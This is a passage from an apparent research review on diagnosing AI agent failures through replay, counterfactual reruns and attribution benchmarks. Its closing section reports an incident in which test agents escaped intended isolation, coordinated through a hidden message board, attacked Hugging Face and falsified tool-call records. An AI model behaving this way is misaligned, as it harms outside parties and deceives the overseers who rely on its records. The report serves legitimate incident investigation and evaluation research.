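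A large sample reduces noise in an average, but it doesn't stop chance variation from inflating the share of documents above a threshold. If a rerun takes one extra turn by chance, its score rises to 1.6 and the deleted document counts as useful. If, for instance, 30 percent of unchanged reruns also scored above 1.4, the deletions would account for only about 7 of the 37 percentage points.

Deleting any document changes the prompt, and a small model may then word its next query differently even if the document was irrelevant. Unchanged reruns would not control for this effect. The researchers could measure it by replacing a document with unrelated text of the same length.

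The published counts give some reason to suspect that such disturbance explains much of the result. Of the documents that helped the one-off reader, 34 percent were causally useful, compared with 37 percent of those that didn't. The share was about 37 percent for documents with high relevance scores and for those with low scores. One would expect similar shares if deleting any document had about the same chance of upsetting the run. The average effects are also small. Deletion added 0.13 turns but slightly improved both the final answer and the next search.

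Noise in the causal score would also pull its correlation with anything else towards zero. So although one-off usefulness didn't predict what happened in these reruns (the correlation was −0.026), it may still be related to a document's real contribution. Passages like the one about Lingle clearly exist, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

### Replacing one action and subtracting a placebo

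Canale and Soulis compute every score by subtracting the result of a paired placebo, an unchanged rerun in which the agent repeats its own action at the chosen step. Their benchmark, ReplayRCA, simulates the back office of an online shop, and one of its three types of task closely resembles the refund example. In this task, the agent has to find the current policy on late deliveries among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and pay the right amount. An ordinary program then checks the final records, where refunds must be correct to the cent.

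The simulation is deterministic, so the software can restore any earlier moment by replaying the recorded actions from the start. Before changing anything, it checks that every observation exactly matches the original. The simulation computes the result of the replacement action, so the text the agent reads stays consistent with the shop's records.

In the after-the-fact diagnosis test, a model reads the complete transcript of a failed run and is told that the run failed, but not why. It picks one step and one replacement action for that step. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from the placebo. The software removes or shortens free text in the replacement to stop the diagnosing model from sending the agent instructions.

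Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agent was unlikely to avoid by luck if it tried again. The agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task and succeed at most one time in five when restarted from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each, and 41 of the failures came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The results may not apply to occasional slips or to stronger agents.

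Thirteen models diagnosed these 62 failures, five of which no model repaired. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3 points, but it reached 47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers split the failures into random halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47. The researchers estimate that it would take about 84 failures to distinguish two models 10 points apart.

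One late-delivery run shows how the scoring works. The agent had failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete, and the models proposed four kinds of repair:

| Replacement | Models | Successes after replacement | Successes after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
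| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Step 42: refund 12.26 instead of 2.66 | 1 | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

In the last row, the agent succeeded three times when it repeated its own refund (the placebo) and never when it made the suggested one, so the repair scored −60 points. Without the placebo, the repair would have looked ineffective rather than harmful.

The placebo controls for luck and for the effect of restarting, but not for any general benefit of doing something different. Making an agent look up almost any record might give it another chance to notice a mistake. A second control that substitutes an arbitrary harmless action would show how much of the 51 points came from the diagnosis.

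Canale and Soulis also ran a test in which the model had to intervene at the last step. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose the step and 28.1 when it could choose only the action, a loss of 17.1 points (interval 6 to 28). They included the test because a program that always names the last step can appear good at diagnosis on some other benchmarks.

### Diagnoses scored against labels

Most benchmarks of this kind compare a diagnosis with a label instead of testing it by rerunning the agent. The best known is Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition is counterfactual, but three experts applied it by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. The work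 took them about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and the group settled those cases by discussion.

Who&When's definition of a decisive error also assumes that every action after the correction is right. ReplayRCA instead lets the same agent continue, and that agent may make another mistake. An error can therefore meet Who&When's definition even if the agent would rarely have succeeded after the error was corrected.

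*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a successor benchmark with a different definition. Three experts with access to the complete record, including each agent's inputs, marked the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Under Who&When's definition, step 5 would be labeled because correcting it could have prevented the failure. But the agent could still have read the policy at step 30, so failure became inevitable only when it issued the refund at step 40.

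Some failed runs contain no action that put the goal out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service tasks in which agents often stopped early or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. They used replay to look for such an action and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11 percent). For the rest, their benchmark by convention labels the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

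A rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, therefore matched the labels for 67, 88 and 96 percent of failures in three parts of the benchmark. On failures with a step that replay could confirm, the rule did about as well as guessing. The labeling convention also affected models that did read the runs. Mistral-Small-24B matched 41 percent of the labels in one part, and 85 percent after the researchers told it that giving up counted as the decisive step.

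The range of 67 to 96 percent doesn't apply to the human labels in Who&When, where Naagarajan and Streif found that rules based on position did much worse. Canale and Soulis cite the range as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general. Recent methods do much better than the original ones. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the log into a graph showing which outputs later steps reused, then trace the error backwards through the graph. The table shows how often each approach named the labelled step.

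| Part of Who&When | Best rule based on position | Best original method | Bakish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 runs by automatically designed teams | 15.9% (first step) | 25.5% | 55.2% |
| 58 runs by a hand-designed team | 12.1% (last step) | 8.8% | 29.3% |

The best original method did worse than the last-step rule on the hand-designed team. The newer scores are well above what position alone can explain, and Naagarajan and Streif concluded the same about six of the ten published results they checked. Much of the improvement comes from stronger models. Bakish and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4 percent on the first group just by reading the plain log.

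These scores still measure agreement with expert opinion, and several answers may be defensible. Naagarajan and Streif examined TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, and found that 81 percent of the runs had more than one marked error. The average was about four per run.

Canale and Soulis used their own set of failures to compare how often each model agreed with the others and how well it made repairs. They had no human labels, so they treated the step the other models chose most often as the right answer. GPT-6 Astra agreed with that choice most often, in 87 percent of cases, but ranked eighth in repairs. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since the repair ranking is unreliable.

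### Why a repair need not be the original cause

A successful repair shows that changing one step was enough to make the run succeed, but changing a different step might also have worked. If the agent skipped the policy at step 5 and refunded too much at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could repair the run. ReplayRCA accepts either step as the answer, while scoring against a label for the original cause would accept only step 5.

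The later repair can even score higher. An agent that reads the policy at step 5 can still misapply it over the next 35 steps, but little else can go wrong after a correct refund at step 40. In ReplayRCA, replacements that redid a faulty operation raised success by 46.5 points on average, and those that made the agent read something it had skipped raised it by 41.1. The two groups involved different failures, so the gap may have other explanations.

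In 117 diagnoses, the models chose the final step without being told to, and the agent then succeeded 90 percent of the time. Canale and Soulis explain that these runs were missing only one action at the end. If an agent declares the task complete without emailing the customer, replacing that declaration with the email repairs the run. But whatever led the agent to overlook the email happened earlier, and the repair doesn't identify it.

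Correcting one cause of a failure can also leave the task failing because of another. If an agent misreads the policy and also refunds the wrong order, correcting either mistake leaves the other. Repairs in ReplayRCA raised success by an average of only 13.4 points when the final records contained three or more kinds of error. The average gain was 73.5 points when the only problems were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

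Some causes are outside the agent's control. For example, the shop's search might return last year's policy, which the agent then follows correctly. A diagnosing model that finds the current terms elsewhere in the transcript can repair the run by changing the payment. The customer in that run gets the right refund, but the old policy stays in the search index and can cause the same error in the next complaint.

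## Tests of whether a run can be reproduced

When researchers restart an agent partway through a run to test a change, they assume that the restart begins in the same state the original run was in at that step. If it doesn't, they may mistake an effect of the restart for an effect of their change. *Replay* means executing a recorded run again, either in full or up to a chosen step. *Replay fidelity* is how closely the replay matches the original in a stated respect, such as printed output or database contents.

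### Record and replay

Programmers face a similar problem with bugs that appear once and then vanish. What a program does depends on its code, its starting state, and inputs that the code doesn't determine, such as the time, random numbers, network messages, and when the operating system switches between tasks. A record-and-replay debugger saves every such input during the original run. It then runs the code again with the saved values, so a program that read the time as 14:02 reads 14:02 again. The debugger doesn't need to save anything else, because the processor will compute the rest the same way.

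For the refund run, the recording would contain the model's replies, the order row and the search results, while the refund function could run again. An investigator could return to the moment before the payment without calling the model or contacting the search vendor.

If the investigator changes a step, the new run may need inputs that the recording doesn't contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when training coding agents for *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. Their method revisits up to four steps of a training run, tries a different action at each, and judges the original action by the difference in the final result. The tests for some tasks send web requests, so the researchers recorded each request and response while running a known correct solution. When the tests run again, any request with the same method, address and contents receives the recorded response. If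 a request has no match, the software reports an error and the researchers drop the task. They also froze the set of software packages a task can install, so that updates can't change later runs.

Before training, they ran the correct solution to each task three times, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order, and kept the task only if the same tests passed every time. This removed 6.8 percent of the candidates from one collection and 9.4 percent from another, leaving 3,472 tasks. Most of the discarded tasks in the first collection depended on the order in which Python listed the items in a set, on similar randomness, or on time zones. Three runs are a weak test of any single task, though, because if a task's tests came out differently one time in ten, all three runs would still agree 73 percent of the time.

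### Different texts at temperature zero

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where one would expect the same text each time. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Mahale recounts that the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd.

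The Lab found that repeated runs differ mainly because the number of other requests the server is handling varies. A server groups requests into batches to save time, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the total. With four digits of precision, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Such a rounding difference rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied, but once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text. Many people had blamed parallel processing, in which the cores of a chip may finish their work in a different order each time, but Willison (2025) quotes the Lab's reply that a model's calculation usually contains no step where the order of finishing matters.

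The Lab rewrote the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were then identical. Mahale adds that this holds only for one type of processor and one version of the software. An investigator who replays a run after an upgrade may therefore still get different text, and customers of a hosted model control neither the processor nor the software version.

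Later measurements fit this account, but the samples are small. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent three recorded requests to a hosted model again, with the same seed and a temperature of 1. The reruns diverged from the originals so quickly that 52 of their 56 calls no longer corresponded to an original call. In the four pairs the researchers could compare, the replies never matched. The hosted service may have ignored the seed, which would be enough to explain this result at that temperature. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 replies and both complete runs matched exactly.

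Li and colleagues provide a rough figure for how much the results of complete agents vary between runs. They tested two untrained agents three times each on 500 programming tasks at temperature zero. For each agent, the share of tasks solved had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, or about 7 tasks. Some of this variation came from the software environment rather than the model.

Recorded replies remove the problem for every step before the investigator's change. After the change, the model has to write new text, which may differ because of the change or because of the server's workload.

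### Rerunning 71 failed runs

A researcher can test the environment alone by rerunning the code an agent wrote, without calling the model. Liu and Lu (2026) did this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* using AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps for messages, music, email and payments, each with its own database. The agent acts by writing short pieces of Python. Liu and Lu took all 71 failed runs from a set of 147 old runs by a version of GPT-4o.

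Liu and Lu reran each run twice under two settings, for 284 attempts. The first setting used the declared configuration, including the random seed of 123. The second also reset the random-number generator to 123 before every piece of code. A run counted as reproduced if both attempts matched the original's printed output, its database changes, and the benchmark's verdict, including the number of tests passed. They then relaxed the comparison.

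| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 | 26 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

One run was too slow to finish, even with ten minutes allowed, which is why no column reaches 71.

Most of the gap of 26 comes from login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in. AppWorld chooses each token's expiry time at random, and in 25 runs the first difference between the original and the reruns under declared settings was a printed expiry time. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original. The other was the run that never finished.

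The experiment doesn't establish that the text differences are harmless. Liu and Lu held the agent's code fixed, whereas a live model would read the changed text before writing its next piece of code. The model would probably ignore a different expiry time, but an investigator who masks such differences is assuming that it would.

The choice of setting also affects which runs are left to study. Under declared settings, Liu and Lu reproduced all 41 runs with at most one login, but only 1 of the 30 with more. They reproduced none of the 20 runs that used several apps, but reproduced 18 of them when they reset the generator. Researchers who kept only the runs that were reproducible under declared settings would therefore have studied mostly short, simple failures. Liu and Lu didn't measure whether this would change the ranking of diagnosis methods.

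In the four runs behind the smaller gap, the printed output and verdict matched but the databases did not. Databases can record the same final contents through different sequences of changes, so Liu and Lu compared the rows themselves. The phone app's rows differed, including its users, text messages and password-reset codes. Each setting produced the same rows in both of its attempts, so the difference between the settings was consistent. The difference didn't affect the verdict because the benchmark checks only what the task requires.

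Two of the 71 runs failed the strict comparison even with the generator reset, because the wording of a Python error message had changed. A different version of Python would explain this, and Liu and Lu couldn't fully establish which software had produced the original runs.

### Identical responses, different rows

A reconstruction can pass all of these checks and still behave differently at the next step. Liu and Lu showed this with a run of 65 interactions and 1,365 requests to the simulated apps. Both settings reproduced the run's output, database changes and verdict, and the rows of the two databases matched. But the reconstructions differed in things these checks don't cover, including the position of the random-number generator.

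They then added one call to both, a request for a password-reset code for the same email address. Both calls succeeded and returned the same response. But the app generates the code at random, so the calls wrote different rows in the music and email apps. The difference disappeared when they set both random number generators to the same position just before the call. They repeated the experiment and got the same results with and without this change.

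The responses the model reads would be the same at this step. They might differ later, if the model opened the email and copied out the code. Either code could be valid, as Liu and Lu note, so the outcome need not change. But the two reconstructions already differ, which matters to anyone using common random numbers to ask what would have happened in this particular run. The check that Canale and Soulis use in ReplayRCA compares every observation with the original, so it would not have caught this case, though it may not need to because their simulation is deterministic.

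Login tokens in the same run led to a larger difference. When Liu and Lu reset the generator each time, every login drew the same expiry time and so produced the same token. Under declared settings, 20 logins produced 20 tokens. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to use the first token to read some data and create a playlist. Under declared settings, both requests succeeded because logging out had cancelled a different token. With the generator reset, logging out cancelled the only token, and the app refused both requests. The app keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing databases could not have revealed the difference.

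To confirm the explanation, Liu and Lu changed which token the program treated as current. Under both settings, the app refused the requests when this token matched the first one and accepted them when it differed, though only one of the two planned repetitions with a different token finished. The original run's logs also contain a single token, so the version with resets is probably the faithful one. If so, the rerun under declared settings would have let an agent do something that was impossible in the original, even though it passed every check.

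Liu and Lu selected this run because it was informative, so it can't show how common such cases are. They also replayed 12 runs from a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and found no differences. About three quarters of the calls there involved a simulated file system, where randomness presumably matters less.

### Copies that agree with one another

Replaying a long run from the beginning is slow, so many systems save a snapshot and restore it. The usual test restores several copies and checks that they match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this test can pass even when the snapshot is wrong.

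They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose tools can be made to fail at random, and chose 24 states partway through its tasks. A fixed program took the actions instead of a model. They compared snapshots by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if any saved data changes. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed.

| Comparison | 5% of calls fail | 20% of calls fail |
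|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with each other, no seed | 17 | 22 |
| Five restored copies with each other, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run, same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy with the live run, stream position also restored | 0 | 0 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, compared with the live run | 0 | 0 |

The snapshot did not record the program's position in its stream of random numbers. If the live run had used 30 numbers when the researchers saved it, it continues with the 31st. Each restored copy starts a new process with the same seed, so it begins again with the first number. A tool call that succeeded in the live run may then fail in every copy.

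Comparing copies with each other can't reveal this, because they all lack the same information and go wrong in the same way. Setting a seed, which people normally do to make experiments reproducible, made the fault harder to see. Without a seed, the copies disagreed with each other, which someone would have noticed. The seed did little or nothing to bring them closer to the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that copies using unrelated random numbers would have departed from the live run in 45 and 84 percent of states. The seeded copies departed from it in 38 and 83 percent.

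The hash also can't detect a change in something that nobody saved, though it detected all 45 of the single changes that the researchers deliberately made to saved data. A useful test needs a reference that doesn't come from the snapshot, either the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps.

Comparing final results would also have missed the fault. The program retried failed calls until they succeeded, so the benchmark's final grade was the same in every comparison. A model might instead give up on a tool after one failure or switch to another, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure this.

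They found a different problem in AppWorld. When they restored a database by copying its files back, the program kept using the version already in memory and gave no error. They could detect the failure only by checking the database's contents after the restore. They also point out that Min and colleagues, who rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by rerunning recorded steps, fingerprinted the instructions for rebuilding each state rather than the resulting state. Given Liu and Lu's four mismatched databases, some of those states could have differed from the originals.

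### How much replay noise an experiment can bear

Some uses of replay can tolerate errors. Li and colleagues tested this by adding noise to their training method. In a chosen share of the replayed steps, they replaced the environment's output with one drawn at random from the outputs recorded in repeated executions. They then measured the percentage of the 500 programming tasks that the trained agent solved.

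| Replayed steps with noise | One alternative tried per step | Two alternatives tried per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| 5% | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 35.4 |

Ordinary training with the same computing budget reached 33.4 percent. With one alternative per step, 10 percent noise halved the method's advantage over ordinary training, from 2.8 to 1.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. In a separate comparison with the same budget and no added noise, results varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the drop at 5 percent noise could be due to chance.

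The method tolerates noise because it averages over many comparisons, so random errors partly cancel. With this budget, training included about 6,000 runs with up to four restarts each. An investigator explaining one customer's refund can't rely on this averaging.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging doesn't help with errors that all go in the same direction. If every restored copy of the shop's systems lacked the current refund policy, thousands of replays would give a precise estimate of what happens without that policy. Li and colleagues designed their noise to be roughly symmetrical, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle a fault like the missing stream position.

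Accurate replay also takes time. In a profile of 64 training runs, restarts added 71 seconds to a process that otherwise took 100 seconds, and restoring the environment took about half of the extra time. The researchers calculated how the training budget would change if saving, restoring and replaying had more overhead, and trained agents on the adjusted budgets. The method's advantage fell to 1.4 points when the overhead doubled and disappeared when it quadrupled.

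### What a record must contain

These failures show what an investigator needs to have saved. Mahale starts instead from what each causal measure requires and arrives at a similar list, with twelve requirements for a record.

The record has to identify the version of everything that ran. For the model, this includes the version and numerical precision of the weights, the serving software, the type of processor, and whether the results depend on batch size. For the tools, it includes the version of the programming language, since even a reworded error message changes what the model reads. Without these details, an investigator can't tell whether a replay differed from the original because of the agent or because of the software and hardware it ran on.

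Besides files and database rows, the saved state has to include anything else that can affect the next action, such as cancelled tokens, open connections and the current folder. Liu and Lu made two copies of a simulated file system, one complete and one that didn't record which folder was current. Both passed the benchmark's check of visible state, but the same command then created a file in the right folder in the complete copy and at the top level in the other. For outside systems that can't be saved whole, Mahale asks for the data that the tool read and when it read them.

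The minimum to record for randomness is the position of every random stream. Mahale recommends going further and calculating each draw from the run's identifier, step number and repetition number. The draw at step 7 then stays the same even if a tool at step 5 uses more random numbers than it did in the original run. Developers can build this in with no extra effort, but they can't add it to a run that has already happened.

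The record must include the observations and the model's replies in full, because an investigator can't replace a tool's result without knowing what it was. Mahale also asks for the model's probabilities at each token, which the best methods of sharing randomness between two runs require. These take the most storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a run in which the model writes 10,000 tokens would need 2 gigabytes. Mahale accepts that developers may leave the probabilities out and get less precise estimates.

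The law doesn't yet require such records. According to Mahale's reading, the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but doesn't specify the minimum contents of the logs for most of these systems, and an amendment has postponed the logging requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

Finally, the record should include an agreement rate, measured by replaying the run with nothing changed and comparing it with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the earlier intervention methods they reviewed, including Shah's, reported one. The rate means little unless the investigator also states what was compared and when. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after the benchmark's checker had run, the number of reproduced runs fell from 42 to 35 under declared settings and from 68 to 58 with resets. The checker had redirected the export to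 a different database, while the data itself hadn't changed. Liu and Lu restored the match in all ten affected runs with resets by exporting from the original database.

The required match rate depends on the question. Establishing what would have happened in one particular run requires an exact replay, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn may be impossible with a hosted model. For estimating an average effect, replays only have to behave like the original overall, within a margin fixed in advance. Small tests leave considerable doubt in either case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's 24 states were not a random sample, but even if they had been, finding no mismatches would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 14 percent.

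Mahale proposes not reporting any effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays. Suppose the refund agent's decision flips in 5 of 100 unchanged replays. If it flips in 3 of 100 replays after the investigator rewords the policy, that result gives no reason to think the wording mattered.

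## Live environments where the counterfactual is undefined

Unchanged replays show how much a run varies by chance, but only if every replay starts from the same conditions. An investigator can arrange that in a simulated shop, but in a live one the search vendor updates its index, customers react to the refunds they get, and other agents use the same records. Some causal questions about a live run have only approximate answers, and others have no single answer until someone states them more precisely.

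### Three situations for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent paid a refund because the document search returned last year's policy. How much an investigator can learn about what would have happened otherwise depends on where the randomness in the run came from.

In the best case, the shop runs the model and the search software itself and has saved the index and the sampler's draws. An investigator can then rerun the search without the old policy and find out whether this customer would still have received the 20. Li and colleagues give an exact condition for a restored copy. For any fixed sequence of h actions, the copy must produce the same results with the same probabilities as the original would have, and identical results if nothing is random. The number h matters because a copy could be faithful for ten actions and fail at the eleventh, for example when a login expires. The AppWorld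 tests showed that a copy can also look right but lack something that matters later.

Sometimes a tool's results vary at random in a way an investigator can't record, but the probabilities are stable. Suppose the vendor sends each search to one of several servers with slightly different copies of the index, and doesn't disclose which. The old policy ranks first in about 30 of 100 identical searches every day. When the investigator adds the word "current" to the query, it ranks first in only 5 of 100, so the extra word lowers the rate by 25 percentage points on average. But the investigator can't tell whether the word would have helped in the run under investigation, because that depends on which server answered.

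In the hardest case, the conditions change. The customer who got the 20 mentions it in a forum, more people complain about late parcels, and the shop raises its threshold to 7 days. A month later, an investigator asks what would have happened if the agent had refused. Restoring a backup of the order table undoes the recorded payment but not the forum posts. Rerunning the agent on this month's complaints tests it on different customers under a different policy. Without a fixed set of conditions to sample from, it isn't clear what an average over reruns would measure.

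### How much live services vary

One way to tell random variation from a change in the service is to repeat a request after a short gap and again after a long one. If the results differ as much after a minute as after a day, the variation is mostly random, and an average over many requests is meaningful. If the difference grows with the gap, the service is changing.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, sent each of 100 agent-written search queries to Google twice, either almost simultaneously or a week apart. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) asked five AI search services questions with three possible answers (yes, no or mixed) and repeated them after five minutes and after a day. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a 45-day study of four AI search services by Schulte and colleagues. That study measured overlap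 as the number of sources two answers share divided by the total number of distinct sources across both. For example, two lists of ten sources that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.

| Measurement | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google results shared, out of ten | 7.67 | 6.01 after a week |
| Google results at the same rank, out of ten | 5.64 | 2.93 after a week |
| AI answers that changed between yes, no and mixed | 9–27% after 5 minutes | 10–28% after a day |
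| Overlap of sources in AI answers | similar to the longer gap | 0.34–0.42 from day to day |

Google's ordinary results vary by chance and also change over time. Nearly simultaneous searches differed in 2.33 of the ten results, and waiting a week between searches added another 1.66. The AI services varied more between requests, but hardly any more after a day than after a few minutes. Their distribution therefore seems fairly stable over a day or so, although the survey's figures come from a small set of Swiss queries.

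The percentages of changed answers come from runs at temperature zero on the services that let users set it. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overviews answered no, then yes five minutes later. Over two months, the links in AI Overviews overlapped by only 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for ordinary Google results.

Variation also depends on the service. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites cited in repeated answers to the same query and found an overlap of about 0.50 for Perplexity, about 0.40 for SearchGPT and about 0.30 for Gemini. Answers with more citations overlapped about as much as those with fewer. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found more consistent sources for specific product questions than for broad ones.

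Agents that search many times and then write a report vary far more between runs. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial agent the same prompt ten times. The median overlap between two reports was about 0.12 for the organisations, people and other entities they named, and just over 0.01 for the pages they cited. If an investigator traced a claim in one report to a web page, the next report would probably not cite that page. If the next report still made the claim, the page can't have been necessary for it.

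Some evidence suggests that most of this variation comes from retrieval. In an audit of Reddit Answers, which summarises forum comments, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that repeated queries produced almost the same answer when they retrieved the same sources, and a different answer when the sources changed. If other services work the same way, a log of the search results would capture much of the randomness that affects the answer.

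Websites change in other ways. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, because they were out of date and new dates couldn't fix them. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12 percent of sampled tasks from another benchmark expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that results can depend on the tester's location, the time of day and temporary changes on the server. Some sites also react to the tester. *RMSWeb* ran the 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks separately with different browser settings because the site's bot defences responded to the ones used for the other tasks.

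Average scores can stay steady despite all this. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated an evaluation on live websites three times, with up to 2,524 queries in each round, and the standard deviation of the average never exceeded 1.4 percentage points. Single runs may still have varied widely. If half the tasks succeeded and chance decided every outcome afresh in each round, the average over 2,524 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point. In *DR Tulu*, two runs of GPT-4.1 with search gave different final answers to 29.3 percent of 300 questions. A benchmark can therefore rank agents reliably even where nobody can say what would have happened in one particular run.

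### Questions with more than one answer

An undefined question has several answers, and more evidence won't narrow them to one. Which server handled the refund agent's search is instead an unanswered question, because it has one right answer that the investigator lacks the evidence to find.

"What if the search had returned something else?" is undefined because "something else" could be many things, each with its own effect, as with the replacements for "6 days late". A second copy of the old policy would probably change nothing, while the current policy might prevent the payment. More reruns would measure each effect more precisely, but the effects would still differ.

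Epidemiologists have debated this problem for years. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality violate *consistency*, the condition that the outcome a person actually had must equal the outcome they would have had if someone had assigned them the same treatment. This condition is hard to apply to body weight because people can lose weight through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, which affect survival differently. In a reply, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) takes them to imply that people should drop the phrase "obesity-related medical costs" and talk about causes that someone can change, such as soda consumption.

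The economist John DiNardo made a similar argument about the diet drug Redux, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *John DiNardo Hates Freakonomics* (2008). Some people who took Redux developed heart problems, and the consensus seemed to be that the drug's side effects, rather than weight loss, had caused them. DiNardo concluded that asking about the effect of Redux or of exercise makes more sense than asking about "the effect of obesity".

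A defender of structural causal models can reply that the equations define the effect of setting a variable without saying how anyone would set it. This reply works well for the delay in the refund example, where setting D to 4 has one meaning because the rest of the causal model depends only on that number. But the reply works only if the variable is detailed enough that every way of setting it has the same consequences. Even "the search returns the current policy" may not be detailed enough. An investigator could make this true by editing the text that the AI model reads or by deleting the old policy from the index, but only the deletion would affect a second search.

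A counterfactual question can also have several answers because the cases affect one another, which statisticians call *interference*. Suppose two of the shop's agents are handling complaints at the same time, and only one replacement is left in stock. Offering it to the first agent's customer solves the problem only if the second agent hasn't already given it away. The effect of the offer therefore depends on what the second agent does, which the investigator has to specify.

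People's reactions are harder to specify. If the agent had refused the refund, the customer might have accepted this, appealed, or stopped buying from the shop. An investigator can ask what a refusal would have changed if the customer had behaved the same way afterwards, or what it would have changed if the customer had been free to react. The shop can't answer the second question by experimenting on this customer, who has already received the refund.

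The shop could instead refuse refunds to a random group of future customers and compare them with the rest. This would give a valid estimate of the average effect if each customer's behaviour depended only on their own treatment. If customers talk to each other, their behaviour also depends on how many others the shop refused. A trial that refuses 1 percent of customers may then be a poor guide to what would happen if the shop refused everyone.

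### Agents that share storage

Interference between agents is especially hard to trace when the log doesn't record the order of events. Suppose one agent reads the refund policy and another replaces the file, and the log gives both events the same time, 14:02:07. The replacement may have determined the refund if it came before the read, but it can't have influenced that read if it came after. The two orders give different dependence graphs, and the log doesn't show which one is correct.

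A case from July 2026 shows how large this problem can become. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in shared storage, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

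An agent's own transcript shows that it read a message, but not why another agent wrote it. METR therefore relied heavily on tracing which agents had written and read messages. This revealed long chains of influence. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with that agent.

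The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Such estimates can show when activity rose and fell, but they may not show which of two nearly simultaneous actions came first.

Resetting an agent's container caused a different gap. The agent's memory went back to an earlier state and its transcript lost the recent activity, but its messages stayed on the board. A message could therefore keep influencing other agents after its author's memory of it and the record of its writing were both gone. METR estimates that the transcripts it received contain a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small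 tests, but it could not rule out others.

METR could not rerun the agents without the messages because it had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. It relied instead on what the agents read, what they did next and the reasons they wrote down. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, which suggests that the messages strongly influenced them. METR also judged that the group reached some goals that its members probably could not have reached alone. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks, so some might have behaved alike without reading the same messages.

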